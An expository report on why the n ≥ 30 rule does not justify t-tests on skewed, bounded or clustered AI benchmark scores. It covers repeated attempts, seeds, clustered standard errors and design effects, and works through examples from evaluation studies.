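# Does the n ≥ 30 rule justify t-tests on AI benchmark comparisons with skewed, bounded or near-ceiling scores?

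## The rule of thirty, the t-test and their use in model evaluation

A t-test is a way to judge whether an average differs from a reference value by more than chance would explain. AI researchers use it on scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to decide whether one model's higher average reflects a real advantage or a lucky draw of questions. Introductory statistics courses teach a rule of thumb that the test is safe with 30 or more observations, whatever the data look like. Benchmark scores are a hard case for this rule. Many benchmarks mark each item right or wrong, so each item's score can only be 0 or 1. Graded scores have a fixed maximum, and a strong model may solve nearly everything, which leaves only a few failures to distinguish it from its rivals.

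The n ≥ 30 rule does not justify a t-test on skewed, bounded or near-ceiling scores, because the test's reliability depends more on the distribution of the values tested and on how many of them are independent. The t-test can work with well under 30 items if the differences between two models' scores are spread roughly symmetrically around their mean. But it can fail with several hundred items if both models solve almost all of them, because the comparison then depends on a handful of failures.

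### The quantities, on ten items

Suppose two models each attempt the same ten items once and score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Paired difference (A − B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |

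The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of items, n. A paired difference is model A's score minus model B's score on the same item. The mean of the paired differences is 0.2, which equals model A's accuracy minus model B's.

The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their mean. Computing it means squaring each value's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root. For the paired differences, the squares add up to 3.6, so the standard deviation is √(3.6/9), or about 0.63. The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary across new sets of ten items, and equals the standard deviation divided by √n, here 0.63/3.16 = 0.20.

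The t-statistic is the estimate minus its hypothesised value, divided by the standard error. If the hypothesis is that the models are equally good, the hypothesised difference is zero and t = (0.2 − 0)/0.2 = 1.0. The p-value is the probability of a t-statistic at least this far from zero if the hypothesis were true. The t-test finds it using the t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. Its exact shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here n − 1 = 9. The p-value is 0.34. By convention, researchers report a difference only when p is below 0.05, which with nine degrees of freedom requires a t-statistic beyond ±2.26. A gap of 20 percentage points on ten items therefore does not settle which model is better.

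The false positive rate is how often a test reports a difference when there is none, and it should be 5% for a test at the 0.05 level. Coverage is how often a confidence interval contains the true difference over many repetitions, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. Here, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 ± 2.26 × 0.2, or from −0.25 to 0.65. Both rates depend on the t-statistic following the reference curve. If it follows another curve, the formulas still produce a p-value and an interval, but the false positive rate may not be 5% and the coverage may not be 95%.

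Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of the data. Skewness measures lopsidedness as the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and is zero for a symmetric distribution. Kurtosis is the same ratio with fourth powers. It measures how much rare extreme values dominate the spread, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Model A's ten scores have a skewness of −2.7 and a kurtosis of 8.1, because the single failure lies far below the other nine values. The paired differences from the same items have a skewness of only −0.1 and a kurtosis of 2.6. So a test of model A's accuracy and a test of the gap between the models use data with quite different shapes, although n is ten in both.

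### What the central limit theorem leaves open

The usual defence of the rule of thirty is the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) states the theorem for independent observations from one distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ². As the number of observations N grows without limit, the distribution of √N(μ̂ − μ), where μ̂ is the sample mean, approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The original distribution can have any shape, so the theorem also covers answers scored only as right or wrong.

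The central limit theorem describes what happens as the sample size grows without bound, so it doesn't imply any particular N. The distribution of the sample mean approaches a normal curve quickly when scores are symmetric, but slowly when they are skewed.

A second gap, which textbooks pass over more often, is that the central limit theorem describes the mean when σ is known, while the t-statistic divides by a standard deviation estimated from the same data. Slutsky's theorem guarantees that this substitution makes no difference in the limit. In a finite sample, however, the estimated standard deviation also varies, and when scores are skewed, it is correlated with the mean. Each additional failure by model A would lower its mean and raise its standard deviation. A histogram of sample means can therefore look bell-shaped even when the t-statistics from the same samples do not follow the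 t-distribution.

Thirty items are too few to rely on this approximation, even in an easy setting. Bowyer and colleagues simulated single-model evaluations on independent right-or-wrong items, drawing each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is modest, but 100 is more than three times the textbook threshold, and the uniform draw put most of the simulated models far from the ceiling.

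### Where thirty came from

Randahl (2024), in *This is not normal!*, went looking for the origin of the rule after students asked for a reference, and found several candidates, none of them a test of the rule. (Randahl's own simulation of regression models later found thirty too strict for some distributions and too lax for others.)

One explanation for the rule is that statisticians relied on printed tables before they had software. With 30 degrees of freedom, the t-distribution is close to the normal curve. Its two-sided 5% cutoff is 2.04, compared with 1.96 for the normal curve. Using 1.96 instead would give a false positive rate of about 6% rather than 5%, a tolerable error when it saved looking up a different cutoff for every sample size. A discussion on the question-and-answer site Cross Validated, which Randahl mentions, adds that a t-table up to 30 degrees of freedom fits neatly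 on one page. Both explanations concern when the normal curve can stand in for the t-distribution, and they assume that the t-statistic follows the t-distribution in the first place. As Randahl points out, that assumption is in doubt for skewed scores.

Textbooks then turned a convenience into something close to a requirement. In *Statistical Rules-of-Thumb*, Brewer (1988) counted 131 rules of thumb in six best-selling introductory textbooks for the behavioural sciences, all from 1982, and 41% of the rules referred directly to sample size. The recommended sample size for replacing the t-test with its normal-curve version ranged from n = 10 to n = 120. Brewer thought these cutoffs pointless, since the t-test is available at every sample size and there is no need to switch. Other rules went much further than the tables could support. According to one, the t-test is relatively unaffected by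 "rather severe violations of assumptions" once n reaches 25; according to another, samples of 30 or more eliminate bias; a third made n ≥ 30 an assumption of confidence intervals for means. Brewer objected that students come to mistake such suggestions for conditions of the method.

Other sample-size rules concern power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Randahl lists recommendations of at least 200 observations, of 20 for each parameter in a regression model, and of 50 plus the number of parameters, and refers to a 1991 article by Samuel Green for discussion. Low power makes researchers miss real differences. They can also misstate their false-positive rate if the t-statistic's distribution has the wrong shape, and a sample large enough to fix one of these problems may not be large enough to fix the other.

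One rule in Brewer's survey does account for the shape of the data. It requires at least 25 × G₁² observations, where G₁ is the skewness, before using the normal approximation for a confidence interval. The rule comes from a sampling textbook, which called it crude. For a right-or-wrong score with accuracy p, the skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), so the required number of items depends only on the accuracy. It is 30 at an accuracy of about 74%, 178 at 90%, 426 at 95% and about 2,400 at 99%. The formula breaks down at 50% accuracy, where the skewness is zero and so is the required sample, and its output should not be treated as a guarantee. It is useful for showing how much the required sample can vary with skewness, since the requirement is about 80 times larger at 99% accuracy than at 74%, a difference the rule of thirty ignores.

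### The rule and the test in current evaluations

Model comparisons often include no statistical test, so the question of whether n ≥ 30 justifies a t-test does not arise. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations, describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy per model and declaring the higher one better. Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

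That number comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 experts then kept and coded 445. In 16.0% of those, about 71 papers, the researchers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results", so an error bar was enough to count. Elsewhere, the review describes the same figure as the share that "conducted any statistical testing", a narrower description that tends to be the one repeated. The sample includes only papers that introduce a new benchmark, so it does not represent papers that use an existing benchmark to promote a new model. It also leaves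 out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Other surveys found that error bars were more common, but did not find the same for tests. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks on which a language model acts as the judge, audited 628 preprints and found that between 46% and 67% report some form of uncertainty, though fewer than one in four state whether the evaluation ran more than once. It also estimated that the smallest difference such benchmarks can detect at their usual size is 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, while the median of 60 improvements from published papers was 0.28. In medicine, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) examined 56 benchmarks and found that 30% reported a mean and standard deviation over several runs but no formal test between models. These surveys cover different papers and count different things, so the gap between 16% and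 67% does not measure progress.

AI companies' own charts mostly use error bars. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo objects that these bars usually show one standard error on each side, which covers the true value only about 68% of the time, or carry no clear label. Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system. Anthropic explained that its error bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems" (repeated resampling of the observed results) but did not specify whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. The only report Arawjo had come across with labelled 95% intervals was from METR, which evaluates AI models. Readers usually multiply a standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval, but a footnote in the post warns against this when samples are small, which it defines as "n<30".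 The footnote lists non-normal data as a separate reason for caution, so Arawjo does not treat a sample of thirty as enough to resolve the problem of skew. Arawjo's own software package, evalstats, uses a different cutoff. It reports no statistics below 15 items, a threshold Arawjo describes as loosely informed by simulations.

According to Bowyer and colleagues, researchers who quantify uncertainty mostly rely on the central limit theorem, and benchmarks are often small enough for the choice of threshold to matter. Their examples include AIME, with 15 mathematics problems, MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning contests, and LiveBench, with an average of 55 items per task. FrontierMath has around 300 problems, but they are divided into 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems. The rule of thirty would allow a t-test on MLE-bench and LiveBench but not on AIME, whatever the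 models' scores.

The number appears explicitly in the guidelines for Spark-LLM-Eval, an open-source framework that spreads large evaluations over many machines. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, matches tests to types of score as follows:

| Type of score | Sample size | Recommended test |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Any | McNemar's test |
| Continuous, normal | n > 30 | Paired t-test |
| Continuous, not normal | Any | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
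| Ordinal (ranked grades) | Any | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Complex or custom | Any | Permutation test |

McNemar's test uses only the items on which the two models disagree. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the paired differences, and a permutation test compares the observed gap with the gaps produced by randomly swapping the models' labels. The advice for right-or-wrong scores is sound, and it avoids using the t-test on the data for which the rule of thirty is most misleading.

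In the row for the t-test, however, the threshold is unnecessary. If the paired differences are independent and normal, the t-statistic follows the t-distribution exactly at any sample size of two or more. If they are not normal, the guidelines recommend the Wilcoxon test, again at any sample size. The guidelines recommend no test for normal scores with 30 items or fewer, although this is the textbook case for a t-test. Mitra explains that the t-test assumes approximately normal differences, "which holds for large samples by the central limit theorem". This misapplies the theorem, because a larger sample brings the mean of the differences closer to normal but doesn't make the differences themselves any less skewed. The practical harm is probably small, since Mitra built the framework for very large datasets and tested it on 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The risk is greater for someone who applies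 the table to a set of 40 expert-written tasks.

Commercial toolkits use different tests to compare evaluation runs. Microsoft documents a feature in its Foundry service that uses a t-test and colours each result by its p-value. A result is labelled "Inconclusive" if there are too few examples or the p-value is 0.05 or more, and a user cannot tell from the label which applies. The legend gives no minimum number of examples. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator uses McNemar's test and counts how many problems the new model gained and lost.

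Official guidance has so far focused on getting evaluators to report uncertainty at all. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff, with one of its three parts on analysing and reporting results. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that it separates variation due to randomness in a model's outputs from variation due to the choice of test items. Arawjo welcomes such calls but objects that they often don't recommend methods, and that the existing concrete advice tends to assume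 large benchmarks.

NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, treats the number of items in a benchmark as a matter of statistical power. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a power analysis and a check for whether the benchmark is "saturated", meaning that it no longer separates the highest-scoring models. The network puts the interpretation of results outside the document's scope, including whether a particular test suits a particular set of scores.

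A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), addresses the standard error used in t-tests. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's analysis, the usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, gives valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed set of questions. Here n is the number of questions, so running the model several times on each question makes the estimate more precise but does not increase n.

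## What counts as n: items, repeated attempts, seeds and related tasks

One set of results can give several possible values of n. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model that comments on its own mathematical reasoning as it goes. To limit costs, they took the first 30 problems of each benchmark, let the model attempt each problem eight times, and had a second model mark every step as right or wrong. They describe this as 240 "trajectories/samples" per benchmark. An attempt has about 250 steps, so each benchmark has 30 problems, 240 attempts and about 60,000 marked steps. Anyone calculating a standard error has to choose one of these numbers as n, and dividing the same standard deviation by √60,000 instead of √30 makes the standard error about 45 times smaller. All three numbers satisfy the n ≥ 30 rule, so it doesn't help with the choice.

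The n in a standard error is the number of units drawn independently of one another. Repeated attempts at the same problem do not raise it. If a model attempts each of 30 problems eight times, n is still 30 for a claim about problems of this kind in general. When a problem is too hard for the model, all eight attempts will probably fail, and the eighth failure adds little information to the first.

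### Repeated attempts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at Anthropic, works out how much repeated attempts help. Miller splits the score on item i into two parts, sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. The first part, xᵢ, is the average score the model would get over endlessly many attempts at that item. The second, εᵢ, is the luck of one attempt, with variance σᵢ². If the items are independent draws from a large population of possible items, the variance of the mean score is

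Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model and E[σ²] is the average variance due to luck. Averaging K attempts per item divides E[σ²] by K and leaves Var(x) as it was. Only more items reduce both.

In Miller's worked example, items are marked right or wrong and the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so random variation between attempts at the same item accounts for two thirds of the variance of a single attempt. Averaging two attempts per item cuts the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many attempts are made. The table applies these figures to a benchmark of 30 items.

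| Attempts per item | Variance, relative to one attempt | Standard error from 30 item averages (points) | Standard error from treating every attempt as independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 67% | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 50% | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 44% | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 42% | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 33% | 5.3 | 0 |

With eight attempts per item, the standard error is 5.9 points, but setting n to 240 wrongly treats all the attempts as independent and gives 3.2, as the last column shows. A test of the model's accuracy against a reference value would then have a false positive rate of about 28% instead of 5%. More attempts make this worse, because the figure in the last column shrinks towards zero while the true standard error levels off. Miller recommends averaging the attempts within each item and computing the standard error from those averages.

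In the table, four attempts at each of 30 items give a standard error of 6.5 points, the same as one attempt at each of 60 items, but take 120 runs instead of 60. Repeated attempts are still worthwhile when new items are hard to obtain, as with competition problems, but Miller advises against adding more once E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x).

Miller warns against removing the luck by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model always give its most probable answer. On true-or-false items with the same even spread of difficulty, the expected score x becomes 1 for every item the model usually gets right and 0 for the rest. Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of one attempt at the normal temperature. The total variance therefore doesn't fall, and repeating the attempts no longer helps. If a model answers a multiple-choice item without written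 reasoning, a better option is to score it by the probability it assigns to the correct answer. That removes the luck entirely and keeps Var(x) at 1/12.

Comparisons of two models follow the same logic. To detect a true difference δ, Miller's formula requires

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

independent items. Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' long-run average scores, σ_A² and σ_B² are the luck terms, and the z values come from the normal curve. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. In one of Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9 and there is no luck at all, and detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 items. In another, with 198 items, going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to about 7.5. Unlimited attempts would get it only to 6.6, because ω²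 stays in the formula undivided by K.

### Tests over three or five seeds

Many papers on training methods average over the items first and treat the accuracy of a whole run as one observation. Each run uses a different seed, the number that fixes the randomness in training or evaluation. With three or five seeds, n is 3 or 5, and a one-sample or paired t-test has two or four degrees of freedom. To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, the t-statistic must then be beyond ±4.30 or ±2.78, compared with ±2.05 for 30 items. The standard error in such a test measures how much scores vary between runs on a fixed set of items. It does not measure how the models would do on other items.

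He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained small models to adjust the length of their reasoning, evaluated each model with three random seeds, and reported 95% intervals based on the t-distribution. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 52.26% on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, with an interval from 51.96% to 52.56%. The margin is only 0.3 points because each run averaged 32 attempts per problem and every run used the same problems. If difficulty were spread as in Miller's example, an interval for new problems of the same kind would have a margin of about 11 points. The narrow margin measures variation between runs on the same 30 problems, so a reader who wants to know which model is better at competition mathematics needs the wider one.

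The t-test works here with only three observations, far fewer than 30. Each observation is an average of 960 attempts, so its distribution is close to normal, and the t-distribution with two degrees of freedom is about right. But the margin of error is very unstable, because three values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Across the models that He and colleagues tested on the 2025 and 2026 AIME problems, the standard deviation between runs ranges from 0.12 to 2.03 points, so the widest interval is 17 times as wide as the narrowest. Much of this difference is probably chance, because each run had the same number of problems and attempts, and independent attempts cannot produce a true standard deviation above 1.6 points.

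Seeds can also change how a model is trained. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose SAGE, a method for choosing which examples a model learns from. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with SAGE and five times on the full data, changing the order and sampling of the data each time. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, SAGE scored 37.3% and full-data training 36.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. A paired t-test over the five seeds gave p ≈ 0.008, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 4.9.

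The result is good evidence that SAGE would win again if someone repeated the training and tested on the same eight benchmarks. But it depends on the five differences coming from a roughly normal distribution, and five values are too few to check that. A permutation test avoids this assumption, but five pairs allow only 32 ways of swapping the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above 0.05.

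The choice of items is a bigger concern. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so the 40 problems in AMC23 count as much as the 2,818 in CollegeMath. SAGE's lead was 3.5 points on AMC23 and 0.1 on CollegeMath, and AMC23 accounts for about a third of the average gap. Wu and colleagues treat their two smallest benchmarks, AMC23 and AIME24, as only indicative, but they base their conclusion on this average. All five seeds used the same 40 AMC23 problems, so the p-value of 0.008 does not account for the choice of those problems.

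Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores on such small benchmarks vary between runs. They evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME'24 (30 problems, worth 3.3 points each), AMC'23 (40 problems in their version, worth 2.5 points each) and the larger MATH500. They report standard deviations across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is too high to come from sampling alone. Even if every problem were a coin toss, independent attempts would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points on 30 problems and 7.9 on 40. In their later results, over ten seeds, the standard deviations on AIME'24 and AMC'23 go no higher than 9.0, so the 15 may describe the range between runs. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two single runs of the same model would often differ by 5 points or more.

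Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. When they did so, several published gains disappeared. The OpenRS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points over the model they started from, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement.

Running ten seeds reduces the noise between runs but adds no new problems. In the same study, LIMR, a model trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 30.7% on AIME'24 against 20.7% for its base model. The standard deviations across the ten seeds were 3.2 and 3.8, so the gap was more than six standard errors, and a t-test over seeds would find it highly significant. But on the 30 problems of AIME'25, LIMR scored 7.8% and the base model 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such reversals as overfitting, meaning that training had suited the models to the older problems.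 Some of the change may also be due to chance in which 30 problems appeared each year. A t-test over the AIME'24 seeds could not have detected either cause.

Seeds also don't capture every difference between runs. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five sets of machines with different hardware, accuracy on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If every seed runs on the same machine, the standard error doesn't include this variation.

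### Items that share a source

This report has so far treated items as independent, but often they aren't. Reading-comprehension benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and MGSM includes each of its 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages. Items with a common source form a cluster. If a model misreads a passage, it may get every question in the cluster wrong, and the number of questions then overstates the amount of evidence.

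Miller's correction is the clustered standard error, which social scientists have long used:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄).

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_{i,c} is the score on item i of cluster c, and s̄ is the overall mean. The sum covers all pairs of different items in the same cluster. If two items in a cluster both score above the mean, or both below it, the product of their deviations from the mean is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products cancel on average and the formula gives the ordinary standard error. If all items in a cluster always get the same score, each cluster counts as one observation.

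Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

All three benchmarks far exceed any textbook sample-size threshold, but on DROP the ordinary standard error is only a third of what it should be. RACE-H questions also share passages, yet its standard error needs almost no correction. The size of the correction therefore has to be estimated from the data.

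Survey statisticians summarise it in one number, the design effect. For clusters of m items each, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent items by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters. It is 0 if items from the same source are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always receive the same score. Squaring MGSM's ratio of 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5. With ten items per cluster, that implies a ρ of about 0.28. MGSM's 2,500 items are therefore about as informative as 700 unrelated ones (2,500 / 3.5).

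The formula also covers repeated attempts, since the attempts at one item form a cluster. In Miller's example ρ is 1/3, so eight attempts per item give a design effect of 1 + 7 × 1/3 = 3.33. The 240 attempts from 30 items therefore give the same precision as 240/3.33 = 72 items attempted once. The t-test still has only 29 degrees of freedom, because the standard error is calculated from 30 independent item averages.

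These ratios apply to one model's score. To compare two models, Miller applies the clustered formula to the paired differences. If a passage lowers both models' scores equally, its effect cancels out, and the design effect may be much smaller. The design effect may also stay large, for instance if one model can solve a whole family of problems that the other cannot. An evaluator therefore has to estimate ρ from the paired differences.

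### One hundred problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how shared sources affect a benchmark score. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each, for example by changing the numbers. The pool had 250 templates with 20 variants each, and a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every problem 64 times. Qiu then compared designs that differed only in the number of templates, drawing 1,000 evaluations of 100 problems from the pool for each design. Every evaluation had 16 attempts per problem and the same mix of difficulty levels. Because the score on the whole pool was known, Qiu could count how often a 95% interval contained it.

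| Design (templates × variants) | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, treating problems as independent | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Every row has n = 100 by the usual count. With ten templates, the score varies about three and a half times as much as with 100, and the ordinary interval misses the true value about half the time. Yet the interval's average width stays between 13.4 and 13.8 points in all four designs, because the formula uses only the spread of the scores and n = 100. Qiu notes that two candidates tested on such concentrated subsets could differ by 10 points or more through noise alone.

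The cause is the correlation between variants of the same template, with ρ about 0.74. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so further variants add little information. The design effect for ten variants is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent problems. At this ρ, going from five variants per template to ten doubles the number of problems but lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

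The square root of 7.66 is 2.77, but the measured spread grew by a factor of 3.49. Qiu traces the gap to the 100-template design, which uses a large share of the 250 templates. A draw that takes much of a pool varies less than the formula assumes, which also explains why the design's coverage is 0.99 instead of 0.95. After allowing for the size of the pool, Qiu used data from 15 of the original questions to predict a ratio of 3.49 for problems based on the other 85, and the measured ratio was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and the worst single predictions were off by 13% to 16%.

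Clustering is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu took the public results of 129 AI systems and simulated evaluations of 40 tasks. For the median system, repositories account for only 3.4% of the variance in results, and much of that reflects differences in task difficulty. Simulated scores had a standard deviation of 7.1 points with 40 random tasks and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. By Qiu's estimate, the second design is about as precise as 26 random tasks. With all 40 tasks from one repository, coverage of the ordinary interval fell from 0.95 to 0.83. Five tasks from each of eight repositories did slightly better than a random draw, because this design covers most of the eligible repositories and the score depends less on which ones are chosen.

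ρ values of 0.03 and 0.74 thus lead to very different answers for the same number of items and sources. Qiu cautions that ρ is specific to a model and benchmark. Across the 129 systems, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, and the GSM-Symbolic results come from one small model.

### When there are too few clusters

Because the sources are the independent units, the obvious fix is to base the standard error on them. This works well for DROP's 588 passages, but with ten templates, n is only 10 and the small-sample problem returns.

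If ten templates have the same number of items, averaging the scores within each template leaves ten numbers, and a t-test on them has nine degrees of freedom and a cutoff of 2.26. Miller's formula with the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval about 18% too short, because 1.96 is too small for nine degrees of freedom and the formula slightly underestimates the variance. Even if the ten averages came from a normal distribution, the interval would contain the true value only about 90% of the time.

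Resampling has the same weakness. A cluster bootstrap repeatedly resamples whole clusters with replacement and measures uncertainty by the spread of the resulting means. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu's template bootstrap did far better than the ordinary interval, but its coverage was still only 0.85 with ten templates. Those ten were split across three difficulty levels, so each level had only three or four templates to resample. On SWE-bench, coverage was 0.91 with eight repositories, 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. With one repository, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues also found that coverage was too low for intervals based on the central limit theorem in simulations with clustered questions.

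Economists and education researchers have studied this problem for decades because their data often come from a handful of states or schools. As Qiu notes, their work shows that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. A standard remedy is to scale up the deviations within each cluster, a correction known as CR2 that offsets the bias in the variance, and to use a t-distribution instead of the normal curve. The Satterthwaite approximation sets the t-distribution's degrees of freedom, giving fewer when the variance estimate is unreliable.

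In *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016), Pustejovsky and Tipton explain that the degrees of freedom depend on how the data are distributed over the clusters as well as on the number of clusters. There is one degree of freedom fewer than there are clusters if the clusters are balanced, but there can be far fewer if they are not, so the number of clusters alone is not enough to tell whether a correction is needed. They repeat earlier advice to use CR2 and the Satterthwaite degrees of freedom routinely, even when there seem to be plenty of clusters.

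This is why thirty clusters can be too few. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks from 30 repositories, with 210 tasks in one repository and 10 in each of the others. If the repositories were of equal size, the correction would give 29 degrees of freedom for the mean score. With these sizes it gives about 5, and the cutoff rises from 2.05 to about 2.55. The large repository contains 42% of the tasks, so anything peculiar to it has an outsized effect on the mean, and the other 29 give little indication of how big that effect might be. Earlier studies found the approximation dependable only above four or five degrees of freedom, so this benchmark is close to the limit of what the correction can handle, even though it would meet the n ≥ 30 rule if n counted clusters instead of items.

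An evaluation with only one or two sources contains almost no information about how sources differ, and no correction can recover it. Qiu therefore estimates ρ from a pilot study or from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, then widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). On the concentrated designs, this restored coverage to between 0.93 and 0.98 on GSM-Symbolic and to 0.94 or 0.95 on SWE-bench, where results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. A pilot on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself, so it is worth running only if many evaluations share the estimate.

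Qiu reports that the method worked for average accuracy per attempt but not for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage with ten templates reached only 0.76. A design effect can also come from something other than shared sources. On MATH-500, which has no source labels, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty and drew whole groups at a time. The formula fitted well and raised coverage from 0.58 to 0.95. When Qiu instead kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels constant from draw to draw, the ordinary interval already had a coverage of 0.99 and needed no correction.

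## How skew distorts one-sample and paired t-tests

A t-test assumes that the t-statistic follows the t-distribution. With skewed scores it may not, even if n correctly counts the independent units. The same analysis applies to one-sample and paired tests, because a paired t-test is a one-sample test of whether the paired differences have a mean of zero.

### Why skew harms the t-statistic more than the mean

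Suppose models A and B receive graded scores between 0 and 1. B beats A by 0.1 on 80% of all possible items, and A beats B by 0.4 on the other 20%. The paired differences (A − B) are either −0.1 or +0.4. Their mean is zero, so neither model is better on average. Their standard deviation is 0.2 and their skewness is 1.5, because A's rare large wins form a long right tail.

A sample of 30 items should contain about six of A's large wins. The table shows the results for samples with two, six and ten.

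| Large wins for A | Mean difference | Standard deviation | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.067 | 0.127 | −2.88 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.203 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.067 | 0.240 | +1.52 |

The mean is equally far from zero in the first and last rows, but only the first t-statistic is beyond the cutoff of ±2.05. A sample with too few large wins has a low mean and a small standard deviation, which moves the t-statistic further from zero. A sample with too many has a high mean but a large standard deviation, which moves the t-statistic closer to zero. Over all possible samples of 30 items, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that B is better 4.4% of the time and that A is better 0.9% of the time, when both figures should be 2.5%.

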